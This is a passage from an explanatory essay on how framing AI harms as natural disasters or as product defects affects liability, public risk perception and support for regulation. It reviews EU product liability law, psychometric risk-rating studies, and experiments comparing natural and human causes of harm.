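The European Union went further in 2024 by adopting a new Product Liability Directive to replace a law from 1985. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, so a company cannot avoid liability by arguing that software is intangible. An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the person shows that it is likely. A company may also be liable for a defect that it introduces in a later update.

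European law gives companies a defence that somewhat resembles an act of God. A company can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. AI developers have an unusually good claim to it because they often cannot predict what training will produce. But using it would be awkward for them, since a company that argues that no test could have found the fault has to explain why it released a system that nobody knew how to test.

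### Does either comparison fit AI?

Critics of natural-disaster framing argue that it hides developers' choices about training data, tests and release dates. Human-like language about AI draws the same criticism. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) gives the example of a law that includes the phrase "AI verifies identity". Brookings wants lawmakers to specify instead which contractor uses the face-matching algorithm, which developer trained it and on what data. Maas notes that even calling AI a "black box" can hide human decisions and make the technology seem impossible to change. Florida's lawyers go further, arguing that OpenAI deceives consumers by designing ChatGPT to use first-person pronouns and emotional language.

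More precise wording would clearly help a court or regulator work out who owes what duty. It is less clear whether it would change whom the public blames, because human-like language made no substantial difference to opinions about AI in the experiment by Hou and colleagues.

In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev concluded that three camps in the AI debate all present AI's path as largely fixed unless society adopts their own remedy. They compared how much power one text from each camp gives people over the future of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligent AI could kill everyone and proposes a global "off switch". The investor Marc Andreessen wants AI to develop as fast as possible and favors free markets. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) concentrates on present harms such as discrimination and calls for community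 control. In the researchers' view, such stories make moderate policies harder to consider. They also cite earlier research by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that government documents from China, the United States, France and Germany presented AI as inevitable.

Their charge of fatalism is only partly convincing. A town engineer who says the river will flood unless the town builds a levee is not a fatalist, and MIRI would have no reason to ask for an off switch if it thought nobody could use one. The study also rests on one text per camp, and the researchers did not trace how these stories reach policymakers. The study is still a useful warning against assuming that only people who fear AI describe it as unstoppable, since Andreessen is an enthusiast and the governments were mostly announcing plans to profit from the technology.

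The product comparison also has critics, who mainly object that it understates the danger. A carmaker can recall a car with bad brakes, but a developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), because anyone can keep a copy. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology partly for this reason, and adds that an AI accident can now spread around the world in hours. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, issued after a security breach, combines the ideas of a faulty product and widespread harm. It describes systems "released without sufficient safeguards" and consequences that reach far beyond the companies that develop them.

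The argument about recalls is strong for models that people can download but weak for ChatGPT, because OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers and can change or withdraw it faster than any carmaker can recall its cars. Makrehchi himself thinks that standards, audits and liability can deal with most present uses of AI, but he wants stronger controls for extreme uses, such as staged release and kill switches.

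Compensation is a harder problem, because the threat of a lawsuit encourages care only up to the amount that a company can pay. Suppose that a company worth $10 billion plans to release a system with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage to society is 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion. But the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million. A $500 million safety measure that removes the risk would save society far more than it costs, but it would cost the company five times its own expected loss. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if an insurer were willing to cover so large a loss, but no insurance would help after human extinction, because nobody would be left to claim. This is a serious objection to relying on lawsuits, but a much weaker one to the comparison with medicines, since a drug regulator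 can refuse approval before anybody takes the drug.

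## Rating studies: where AI stands among other hazards

Critics fear that calling AI a product makes it sound tame. Whether it does depends partly on how frightening people already find products, natural disasters and AI. Since the 1970s psychologists have studied such fears by asking people to rate many hazards on the same list of qualities. This approach, called the psychometric paradigm, helps explain why people fear some hazards more than others that kill far more people.

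### How a hazard gets its position

Researchers ask people to rate each hazard on several qualities, often from 1 to 7, and average the answers. The ratings below are invented. A 7 means the hazard is greatly dreaded, kills many people at once, is very new, or is not understood by science.

| | Dreaded | Catastrophic | New | Unknown to science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
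| Pandemic | 6 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Faulty car | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AI | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The correlation between the "dreaded" and "catastrophic" columns is 0.98, as is the correlation between "new" and "unknown to science". Correlations between a column in one pair and a column in the other are no higher than 0.22, so the four columns contain little more than two separate pieces of information.

Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding such groups, called factors. It also gives each quality a loading, a number that shows how strongly the quality is associated with the factor. Here a plain average of each pair is close enough. The hurricane averages 6 for dread and 1.5 for unknown risk, the pandemic 6.5 and 3, the faulty car 2.5 and 2, and AI 5 and 5.5. In this example, AI is nearly as dreaded as the hurricane but much less familiar than the hurricane or the car.

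### Thirty hazards in 1978 and 2013

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published the founding study in 1978. Their 76 participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, rated 30 activities and technologies on nine qualities. The list included skiing, power mowers and nuclear power. Two factors accounted for 80 percent of the variation in the ratings.

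By 1987, when Slovic published *Perception of risk*, psychologists were calling these factors dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk combined lack of control, catastrophic and fatal effects, a feeling of dread, and an uneven split of risks and benefits. Unknown risk covered effects that are unobservable, new, delayed, or poorly understood by scientists and the people exposed. The uneven split could matter for AI, because a company may profit from a system whose failures harm other people.

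Nuclear power was rated at or near the bad end of every scale, according to *Rating the Risks*, an early account of the research. X-rays were not, although they also involve radiation. Nearly 40 percent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous, while an official safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. Experts' judgments of risk closely followed the number of deaths in an average year and were unrelated to the nine qualities. A member of the public and an expert could therefore agree on how many people a technology had killed but disagree on how risky it was.

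In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in August 2013. People ranked the 30 hazards in much the same order of risk as in 1978, with a correlation of 0.83. Nuclear power had fallen from an extreme position on unknown risk to tenth place, which suggests it had become more familiar, but it was still the most dreaded item.

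Control seemed to have moved to a different factor. The table gives the loadings of four qualities, with the sign for control reversed so that a higher number means less control.

| | Unknown risk, 1978 | Dread risk, 1978 | Unknown risk, 2013 | Dread risk, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of control | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Involuntary exposure | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Feeling of dread | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
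| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

Lack of control went mainly with unknown risk in 1978 and mainly with dread risk in 2013. But in 1978 the feeling of dread also had a high loading on the factor for unknown risk, so the labels exaggerate the change. Multiplying two qualities' loadings on each factor and adding the results gives the correlation that the factors imply between them. For lack of control and dread, that is:

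- 1978: (0.83 × 0.67) + (0.24 × 0.60) = 0.70
- 2013: (0.34 × −0.20) + (0.88 × 0.90) = 0.72

People therefore dreaded uncontrollable hazards about as much in 1978 as in 2013, but the link between lack of control and being unknown to those exposed weakened from 0.64 to 0.36. Both samples were small, and Fox-Glassman and Weber treat the differences between the years as rough.

Participants also judged how much safer each hazard would have to be to be acceptable, and the instructions explained that an unacceptably high risk called for "serious action, such as legislation". In 1978, the riskier a hazard seemed, the more people wanted its risk reduced, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two halves of the sample. In 2013 the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, yet on average people found their current level of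 risk acceptable. Motor vehicles seemed less risky, but people wanted them to be five to eight times safer. Making AI sound more dangerous might therefore do little to increase support for regulation if people think they have to live with the danger.

None of the 30 items is a natural hazard, so neither study can compare hurricanes with products. They do show how much products differ from one another. These are average ratings from 2013, with 7 meaning the most dread, the most catastrophic and the most control:

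| | Dread | Catastrophic | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home appliances | 1.8 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Prescription antibiotics | 2.3 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Motor vehicles | 2.6 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Commercial aviation | 4.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Nuclear power | 5.3 | 6.0 | 2.2 |

Campaigners who compare AI to medicines and cars have chosen products that people do not greatly dread. Aircraft also have manufacturers, safety tests and regulators, but people associate them with accidents that kill hundreds. The critics' complaint that product-defect framing makes AI sound ordinary may apply to comparisons with products such as toasters, but not to comparisons with aircraft.

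### Control as a separate quality

The natural-disaster and product-defect framings differ most in what they imply about control, so it matters whether control is part of dread. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), published in the Journal of Risk Research, examined Americans' views of four risks (COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each). Catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences belonged to the same factor for all four. For two of them, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor.

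The 1978 and 2013 studies compared the average ratings of different hazards. A factor analysis of COVID-19 alone has to use differences between people rating the same hazard, which is closer to a framing experiment, where people read different descriptions of one risk. Describing the risks of consumer products may also require a third dimension. *An integrative framework for mapping the psychological landscape of risk perception* (2024) found three dimensions in two studies of everyday product risks: benefits, dread and individual responsibility.

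To see what could go wrong, add a column for lack of control to the invented ratings, with 6 for the hurricane, 4 for the pandemic, 3 for the faulty car and 7 for AI. Its correlations with the other columns range from 0.42 to 0.65, so it fits neither pair well. Now suppose that an article with product-defect framing lowers AI's rating for lack of control from 7 to 5 and changes nothing else. A researcher who counts control as part of dread would average three numbers and find that dread had fallen:

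- before: (5 + 5 + 7) / 3 = 5.7
- after: (5 + 5 + 5) / 3 = 5.0

The researcher would report that the article had reduced people's dread of AI, although nobody's dread had changed. If support for a pause depends on dread and support for liability depends on who could have prevented the harm, the researcher would then wrongly predict support for both policies.

Another problem is that the usual question about control covers only the people exposed to a hazard. Fox-Glassman and Weber asked whether those people could avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence". Passengers can do almost nothing to keep an airliner in the air, so aviation scores low, even though the manufacturer and the airline can do a great deal. Readers of the product version of the Ostrell story may likewise conclude that the company could have prevented the failure and that a patient waiting for an ambulance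 could not. The standard question would not measure their judgment about the company, which is the one that leads to blame in attribution theory.

A study of expert opinion, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), comes closer to measuring what institutions can control. The research group MIT FutureTech asked experts how severe the harms from AI would be if organisations and governments did nothing new, and how severe they would be with practical and cost-effective safeguards. The difference between the two answers indicates how much of the harm experts think institutions could prevent. The study also treats the severity of a risk and responsibility for it as separate questions. Researchers could put the same questions to the public after showing people one of the two framings.

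### Where AI falls

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which sorts American adults into groups with different views of AI, describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived control, and traffic hazards as familiar. This is a premise of the study, not a finding, but it is plausible. If people already think they have little control over AI, comparing it to a hurricane can't lower their sense of control much further, while comparing it to a faulty product could raise it more.

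The Basel Risk Norms are the largest set of ratings that includes AI, and they cover 1,004 sources of risk. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) compiled them in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*. One group of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe the sources were, and another group of 2,360 rated them on the nine qualities. Each person rated only part of the list, so each source received about 150 ratings of risk and 47 of each quality.

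With so many hazards, the division into dread and unknown risk became less clear. One dimension, made up mostly of qualities related to dread, correlated 0.82 with perceived risk. A second explained only slightly more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness and being unknown to those exposed were related to the main dimension at least as strongly as to the second. The older studies may have separated dread from unknown risk partly because of the 30 items they chose. It is therefore less safe to assume that a framing could make AI seem more familiar without also affecting how much people dread it.

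The nine qualities together predicted 82 percent of the variation in perceived risk. Hussain and colleagues raised this to 91 percent by adding data on word associations, the words people think of when they see another word. The standard questions therefore don't cover everything that makes a hazard seem risky. A comparison such as "AI is like a hurricane" presumably works partly through these associations, so an experiment that used only the nine scales might miss part of its effect.

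The Basel ratings are also old, given how quickly AI has changed. The researchers finished collecting them on 10 October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. People who rated AI then may have been thinking of robots or film villains, and had probably never asked a chatbot for medical advice.

Chapman University's more recent ranking, *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11 High to Low* (2025), places an item about AI seventeenth, just below North Korea using nuclear weapons, which frightened 49.8 percent of Americans. The sixteen fears above it include corrupt officials, economic collapse and polluted drinking water, but no natural disaster or faulty product. This suggests that comparing AI to a hurricane might not make it much more frightening to the average American. But fear of hurricanes must depend heavily on where people live. The ranking also measures only whether people are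 afraid, so it does not show whether AI scores high on dread, unknown risk or both.

A single position for AI among other hazards may not mean much, because people see some uses of AI as much riskier than others. In *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, participants rated how risky an error would be in tasks that AI might take on. The averages ranged from 25 out of 100 for composing a song to 72 for making a medical diagnosis, with driving a car at 71. The factor analysis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* also separated existential risks from immediate ones. An experiment that compares AI to a pandemic in a text about extinction and to a faulty car in a text about chatbots would therefore change the hazard as well as the framing.

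Several studies have asked people to rate many AI scenarios without comparing them with other hazards. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 short statements, such as "AI raises living standards". People thought many of the scenarios likely, risky and not very useful. Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96 percent of the variation in how positively people viewed the scenarios, with benefit weighing more (0.71) than risk (0.50). How likely a scenario seemed made no significant difference.

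The framings also differ in benefits, which influence people's judgments but which the dread and unknown factors leave out. People buy products because they are useful, whereas a hurricane has no benefits to offset its damage. Comparing AI to a medicine may remind people of what they would lose if a regulator kept it off the market. Comparing it to a storm might therefore reduce support for AI even if the perceived risk stayed the same.

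Experts see AI more favourably than the public does. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts on the 71 scenarios. The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit. The two groups were close on medical diagnosis and criminal uses of AI, but further apart on AI that decides legal cases or makes political decisions. Experts and the public seem to disagree less about hurricanes. Brauner and colleagues cite earlier research in which the two groups' views were often similar, especially in places at high risk.

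Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts about 18 large-scale risks, ranging from biased systems to the collapse of civilisation. Voters rated the risks more likely and more harmful than experts did, and the gap was about twice as large for harm as for likelihood. Voters also preferred slower AI development. Both groups considered existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones but much more harmful if they happened.

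The public saw a similar combination of low probability and enormous harm in nuclear power in the 1970s. That combination may help explain why warnings about extinction so often mention pandemics and nuclear war instead of cars. The difference between voters and experts is less certain than it appears, however. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and only 1.5 percent took part. Researchers who worry about AI may have been either more or less willing to answer than others.

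### From a position to the effect of a new description

Averages can conceal disagreement. In the 2013 study, someone who wanted handguns to be ten times safer would have given a score of 10, and someone who would accept ten times the risk would have given 0.1. The study averaged scores by multiplying them together, so the average for these two people would be exactly 1, meaning "acceptable as it is". AI could also look uncontroversial if opposing scores cancelled out in this way.

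A pattern across hazards may also fail to hold among the people who rate any one of them. Suppose that Ann and Ben rate cars and AI from 1 to 7:

| | Cars: dread | Cars: lack of control | AI: dread | AI: lack of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

On average, people dread AI more than cars and consider it less controllable. But Ben considers AI less controllable than Ann does, and he dreads it less. Although the first pattern suggests that lack of control causes dread, neither pattern shows how Ann's dread would change if an article persuaded her that developers could control AI.

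Studies that follow the same people over time get closer to an answer. Frey's *Psychological Drivers of Individual Differences in Risk Perception* examined attitudes to 5G mobile networks among 2,919 people in Switzerland. Perceived risk was strongly related to dread and to trust in the institutions that regulate 5G, and it strongly predicted how people intended to vote on 5G. Frey also ran a field experiment with 839 people based on a national expert report, and found that changes in people's beliefs and feelings were associated with changes in the risk they perceived, though this doesn't show which change came first.

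Participants in the Basel study saw only a word or two, not an article comparing AI to something else, and relied on what they already believed. Reading that AI is like a faulty car would not necessarily bring people's ratings of AI closer to their ratings of faulty cars, because they may reject the comparison or apply only the part about the manufacturer.

Predictions based on ratings could be badly wrong. In the 2013 data, with the other qualities held constant, hazards that were one point more controllable seemed 14.7 points riskier, on a scale where the average hazard scored about 35. Applied to AI, this would predict that people become more afraid of it when they learn that they can control it. The more likely explanation for the result is the list of hazards, which included handguns and cigarettes. People think they have a good deal of control over both, and know that both can kill.

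## Experiments on the same harm with a natural or a human cause

Ratings show how people already see hurricanes, cars and AI. To test whether the cause of a harm matters by itself, researchers keep the harm the same and change only its cause. In a typical design, one group reads that pollution threatens an animal, another reads that a disease does, and both say how much they would pay to help. None of these experiments was about AI, but they are the closest controlled evidence on how people might respond if they came to see harm from AI as something like a natural disaster.

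### Paying to save dolphins

Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues (1993), in *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, asked people what they would pay to prevent or repair threats to health and the environment, some natural and some human-made. People would pay more to save seabirds from oil spills than from a new epidemic disease. Overall, they offered more when the cause was human, though the effect "was not large". The researchers called this the outrage effect.

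Participants in that study judged both natural and human causes, so some may have noticed the contrast and answered accordingly. Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, gave the two versions to different people. They recruited 1,441 visitors to a science museum in San Francisco in 1991 and showed them short headlines such as "Dolphins in the Mediterranean Sea are threatened by pollution", which became "threatened by a new virus" in the other version. About half of the visitors stated how much they would donate through their tax form. Others rated, from 0 to 4, how far they would support extra government action at public expense. Three of the headlines varied the cause:

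| Threat | Natural cause: payment | Human cause: payment | Natural cause: support | Human cause: support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins (virus or pollution) | $6.35 | $18.85 | 1.72 | 2.14 |
| Skin cancer in farm workers (sun or pesticides) | $11.40 | $12.97 | 2.38 | 2.47 |
| Australian mammals (predators or hunters) | $8.35 | $8.49 | 1.57 | 1.83 |

In *Thinking About Global Warming* (2006), the psychologist Jonathan Baron illustrates the effect with the dolphins, rounding the amounts to $19 and $6. But the dolphins account for 88 percent of the sum of the three differences in payment. People offered an average of only 14 cents more when the cause was hunters rather than predators, even though hunters kill on purpose and polluters usually don't.

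For oversight, the support ratings matter more than the payments, and there the cause made no statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence that it had no effect. The cause accounted for 1.3 percent of the variation in payments and 1.0 percent of the variation in support. With two groups of equal size, the difference in SDs is about twice the square root of that share:

- payment: 2 × √0.013 = 0.23 SDs
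- support: 2 × √0.010 = 0.20 SDs

Both effects were small and nearly the same size, but about half as many people answered each question about support, so chance could more easily explain that result. In all three cases, support was higher when the cause was human.

Kahneman and Ritov also varied the remedy, which made little difference to people's answers. Cleaning up 20 toxic waste dumps attracted about as much money and support as cleaning up four. They concluded that such answers mostly express an attitude to the problem and depend little on the solution. If people think about AI in the same way, a message that makes them angry might raise support for whichever remedy a pollster mentions next. The survey by Battiston and colleagues casts doubt on this, because their pessimistic statement made more people want politicians to act but added little support for regulation.

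### Anger at the culprit or a sense of one's own guilt

People might pay more to repair human-made damage because they are angry that somebody caused it, or because they feel partly responsible. *The effect of varying the causes of environmental problems on stated WTP* (Bulte, Gerking and colleagues, 2005) tested both explanations in a field experiment in the Netherlands. People said they would pay significantly more to correct problems caused by humans than problems caused by nature, but there was no sign that moral responsibility mattered.

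The Dutch team also tried two standard ways of getting people to answer questions about imaginary payments more carefully. One was to warn respondents that people tend to exaggerate, and the other was to tell them that their answers might influence a real decision. Both lowered the amounts offered, so the museum visitors' offers were probably too high, although this did not necessarily affect the gap between natural and human causes.

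A second paper from the same team, *Do causes of environmental problems affect Hicksian equivalent surplus?* (2004), examined how much compensation people would demand rather than how much they would pay. This time the cause made no significant difference. The outrage effect may depend on whether people are asked to pay or to accept compensation.

Baron describes an experiment that did find a difference in compensation, using a contrast close to that between a natural disaster and a defective product. He and Ritov asked how much compensation people should receive for injuries such as infertility. Participants thought that someone injured by a drug should receive more than someone injured by a natural disease, even when the amount did not depend on the penalty the drug's maker paid. Unlike the Dutch respondents, who stated what they themselves would demand, these participants judged what an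 injured person deserved, which is closer to the question a jury faces when someone sues an AI company.

Some of the $12.50 gap may reflect hope that the money would work, rather than outrage. Baron points out that people can reasonably expect to control human-made harms more easily than natural ones. A fund could pay for cleaner water in the Mediterranean, but it is harder to see what it could do about a virus in wild dolphins. Hope of preventing harm cannot explain the extra compensation for the drug's victim, because the injury has already happened.

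Baron's own experiment on climate change removed this difference in hope. He told 76 people, recruited online, that warming would shrink some countries' economies by 10 percent in 50 years, and that rich countries could reduce the loss to 2 percent by paying now. The payment worked equally well whatever had caused the warming. Participants lived, or imagined living, in a rich country, and chose how much of their economies the rich countries should give up. When the victims were poor countries, the average answers were:

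| Cause of the warming | Payment by rich countries |
|---|---|
| Nature | 4.51% |
| Other poor countries | 4.14% |
| Rich countries, but not the participant's own | 4.53% |
| Rich countries, including the participant's own | 5.61% |

Participants wanted to pay almost exactly the same amount whether the cause was nature or other rich countries, but about a quarter more when their own country had contributed. Baron concluded that responsibility mattered in this experiment but a human cause alone did not, the reverse of the Dutch result. His sample was small, and he asked what whole countries should pay, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Together, though, they make it hard to treat the outrage effect as a general rule.

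The difference matters for AI because most members of the public had no part in building it. *Linking Human Destruction of Nature to COVID-19 Increases Support for Wildlife Conservation* (Shreedhar and Mourato, 2020) reviews research suggesting that people may pay less for human-made damage if they hold a negligent or polluting firm responsible. The same people might strongly support making the firm pay. In another experiment that Baron describes, participants preferred that companies clean up their own hazardous waste, even if it threatened nobody, rather than spend the same money cleaning up much more dangerous waste from a defunct company. Product-defect framing could similarly increase support for making an AI developer pay while drawing attention away from measures that would prevent more harm.

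### Lightning and power lines

Bad feelings seem to explain much of why people judge harm more harshly when it has a human cause than when it has a natural one. In *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards*, Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) report four experiments in which people judged the same outcome as worse when humans had caused it, such as a given number of birds killed by an oil spill. When the researchers controlled for how bad people felt about the situation, the cause made no further difference to their judgments (full mediation). This result fits Weiner's account of anger, but it doesn't prove that the feeling came before the judgment.

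Siegrist and Sütterlin also gave participants identical information about the risks of nuclear and solar power, but they still judged nuclear power more negatively. Both are technologies, so the contrast between people and nature cannot explain the difference. Participants seem to have interpreted the information through feelings they already had about each technology. Which product AI is compared to may therefore matter as much as whether it is compared to a product or a storm.

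In *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011) measured fear and outrage separately. They asked 185 people, mostly American undergraduates, to compare ten pairs of misfortunes, each pairing a mainly natural one with a mainly artificial one, and told them to treat the two as equally severe. Participants chose which was scarier and which they would prefer if one had to happen. A second group of 91 chose which caused more outrage. The table shows three of the pairs, with the natural version first. Participants not counted in the table were neutral.

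| Pair | Scarier | More outrage | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns from lightning or a downed power line | 69% / 15% | 18% / 60% | 46% / 15% |
| Thirty elderly people die in a heat wave or from a faulty furnace | 9% / 82% | 9% / 69% | 44% / 17% |
| A town evacuates because of a volcano or a power-plant accident | 14% / 62% | 2% / 82% | 63% / 5% |

Lightning frightened people more, but the power line made them angrier. This combination could make the two framings' effects on dread and blame cancel out, but it was unusual. Participants found the artificial version scarier in eight of the ten pairs, including the furnace, the closest to a defective product. A natural cause does not generally seem to make a harm of the same size more frightening. If comparing AI to a hurricane increases dread, it probably does so by making people imagine a larger harm.

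A human cause did not always produce more outrage either. Participants were angrier about lung cancer from genes than about lung cancer from smoking, and 86 of the 89 who answered attributed the smoking case more to the victim's own choices. This suggests that framing AI risk as a product defect will produce less anger if people blame the user, such as someone who followed a chatbot's medical advice without seeing a doctor.

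These comparisons probably exaggerate how much the cause matters to people who read only one account. Participants saw the natural and artificial versions side by side, and Kahneman and Ritov found that the outrage effect seemed smaller when different people judged the two causes. Rudski and colleagues measured preferences and feelings about accidents, which may not carry over to views on policies for preventing them.

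### Losing money to chance or to another player

Diekert, Goeschl and König-Kersting (2025), in *Attribution to anthropogenic causes helps prevent adverse events*, tested whether the cause of a loss changes what people do when real money is at stake. They were interested in climate change, where scientists can now estimate how much human activity contributed to a particular heat wave, and some hope that such findings will persuade people to cut emissions.

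The 3,031 participants played a game in pairs. Each player chose a cautious or a greedy action. Two cautious players each earned a modest sum, a greedy player paired with a cautious one earned more, and two greedy players earned nothing. A random draw could also wipe out both players' earnings. The chance of a bad draw was 40 percent, and about 40 percent of players were greedy, so a greedy player could lose in three ways:

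- another greedy player alone: 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 percent
- the bad draw alone: 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percent
- both at once: 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent

Everyone then played a second round with a new partner and the same odds, which they knew in advance. Learning the cause of the first loss therefore gave them no useful information about the second round, but it still changed their behaviour. Among greedy players who had lost, 45 percent became cautious after learning that the other player's greed had caused the loss, compared with 24 percent after learning that chance had. When they did not learn the cause, 32 percent became cautious after losses from greed and 33 percent after losses from chance.

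Hearing about a human cause thus made players more careful than hearing nothing. They may have become less careful after hearing about a natural cause, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. A critic of natural-disaster framing would expect this result, since people who attribute a loss to nature may see less reason to change their own behaviour.

But these players had helped to cause the losses they learned about. They may have felt regret or guilt, whereas a newspaper reader has done nothing to make an ambulance system fail. The experiment may be better evidence of how a developer would respond to an accident than of whom the public would want to regulate. It also measured the players' own choices, not their support for a rule that would bind everyone.

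### Where COVID-19 came from

COVID-19 gave researchers a rare chance to present people with different causes for the same real disaster without making any up. In 2020 people could read that the virus had passed naturally from animals, that human damage to nature had made this more likely, or that the virus had come from a laboratory. The laboratory account resembles some warnings about AI, in which researchers create something dangerous and lose control of it.

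Shreedhar and Mourato randomly assigned 1,081 people in the United Kingdom to four groups in June 2020. One group read an unrelated article. A second read that the COVID-19 virus came from animals and may have reached people through a market in Wuhan that sold wildlife. A third read the same account with the added claim that people make such outbreaks more likely by destroying wild animals and their habitats. The fourth article added the possibility that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan.

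The article that mentioned both animals and human destruction of nature increased support for conservation policies, especially bans on the commercial wildlife trade. Leaving out the human cause or adding the laboratory weakened the effect. None of the articles significantly changed the average donation to conservation or people's intentions to act, although the third group was more likely to give £10 or more. The researchers chose group sizes to detect effects of about 0.25 SDs, so they could easily have missed smaller ones.

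In an announcement from LSE, the researchers' university, Mourato called the result an "outrage effect". The article may instead have given readers a practical reason to support the policy. Someone who learns that the wildlife trade can start pandemics may want to ban it without being angry at anyone. Readers of that article felt more strongly that firms and governments were responsible for protecting wildlife, which suggests that blame played some part. But the researchers explored the role of blame after the fact and did not vary responsibility separately.

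An American experiment produced nearly the opposite pattern. Antinyan, Bassetti and colleagues (2024), in *Narratives and opinion polarization*, showed people extracts from CNN and Fox News in May 2020 with the names of the outlets removed. One group read that the virus had arisen naturally, another that it came from human error and scientific misconduct in a Chinese laboratory, and a third read neither account. People then gave their views on foreign trade, preventing climate change and scientific progress, and divided 100 points among possible causes of the pandemic:

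| | No account | Natural account | Laboratory account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural origin | 62 | 70 | 51 |
| Laboratory accident | 21 | 18 | 33 |

Both accounts changed what people believed. The natural account also increased average support for climate protection and trust in science. The laboratory account did not change average opinion on any of the three issues, but it widened the gap between Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning states on climate change and trade. A message that blames people can therefore divide an audience without changing its average opinion, particularly when the culprit is already politically controversial.

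Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, in *Framing the Origins of Covid-19* (2020), used policies that fit the two causes more closely. They tested whether believing the virus was natural or engineered affected people's desire to penalise China or to increase funding for biomedical research. Penalising China would punish a suspected culprit, much like suing an AI company, while funding research would prepare for future outbreaks, much like planning for AI accidents.

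The same three researchers surveyed 1,074 people in late April and early May 2020. After a single exposure to the claim that humans had engineered the virus, people were less likely to consider masks, handwashing and distancing necessary, even when the natural explanation appeared alongside it. A human cause can therefore weaken support for precautions against a danger, which we would not expect if its only effect were outrage. However, the claim was a conspiracy theory, and it may have made people distrust the scientists and officials who recommended the precautions. A report that a company released faulty software would not necessarily have that effect.

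These COVID-19 experiments do not show whether blaming a laboratory increases support for stricter laboratory safety rules. That question would be the closest parallel to whether blaming an AI developer increases support for regulating AI developers.

### How far the results carry over to AI

A virus can kill dolphins, and an illness can arise without a drug. AI has no such natural version, because everyone knows that people make it. Comparing AI to a hurricane can therefore only make the human cause less prominent, as the storm version of the Ostrell story does, whereas these experiments removed it.

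The effect should then be smaller. In the American COVID-19 experiment, the laboratory account raised the average probability that people gave to a laboratory accident by 12 percentage points. For a rough estimate, suppose that natural-disaster framing shifts how far people see AI harm as human-made by the same amount, and that their response is proportional to this shift. In the museum study, switching completely from a natural to a human cause changed payments by 0.23 SDs, so the framing would have an effect of 0.12 × 0.23 = 0.03 SDs. Researchers would need about 17,000 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

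The response may well not be proportional to the change in belief. People can know that a company built a system without thinking about the company, so a mere reminder might make them much angrier. Shreedhar and Mourato's experiment offers some support for this, because their third article kept the natural cause and only added a human one. But readers found that account less familiar than the others, so it may have taught them something new, whereas few people would learn from an article on defective AI that companies make AI products.

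The experiments also tried to keep the size of the harm constant, so the outrage effect is mainly evidence about blame. A comparison with a hurricane or a pandemic would not keep the harm constant, and a real message could also change dread.

People can also be more upset, or willing to pay more, without supporting regulation of a company. Even the museum visitors who rated government action were considering publicly funded programmes, such as medical checkups for farm workers. These resemble preparedness and relief more than licensing or liability. Someone furious with Ostrell might refuse to donate towards repairing the dispatch system but still want the company to lose its licence. Answers to these survey questions also may not predict how people vote after real disasters.

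The bans on the wildlife trade come closest to regulating a company, because they restrict what businesses may sell. Support for them rose after people read how human activity could lead to a pandemic. This explanation gave readers both somebody to blame and a reason to think a ban would help. Calling an AI system defective gives them, at most, somebody to blame. An article that also explained which test the developer had skipped, and how a rule could have required it, would be closer to the message that raised support for the bans.

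## Voting and lawmaking after disasters and product failures

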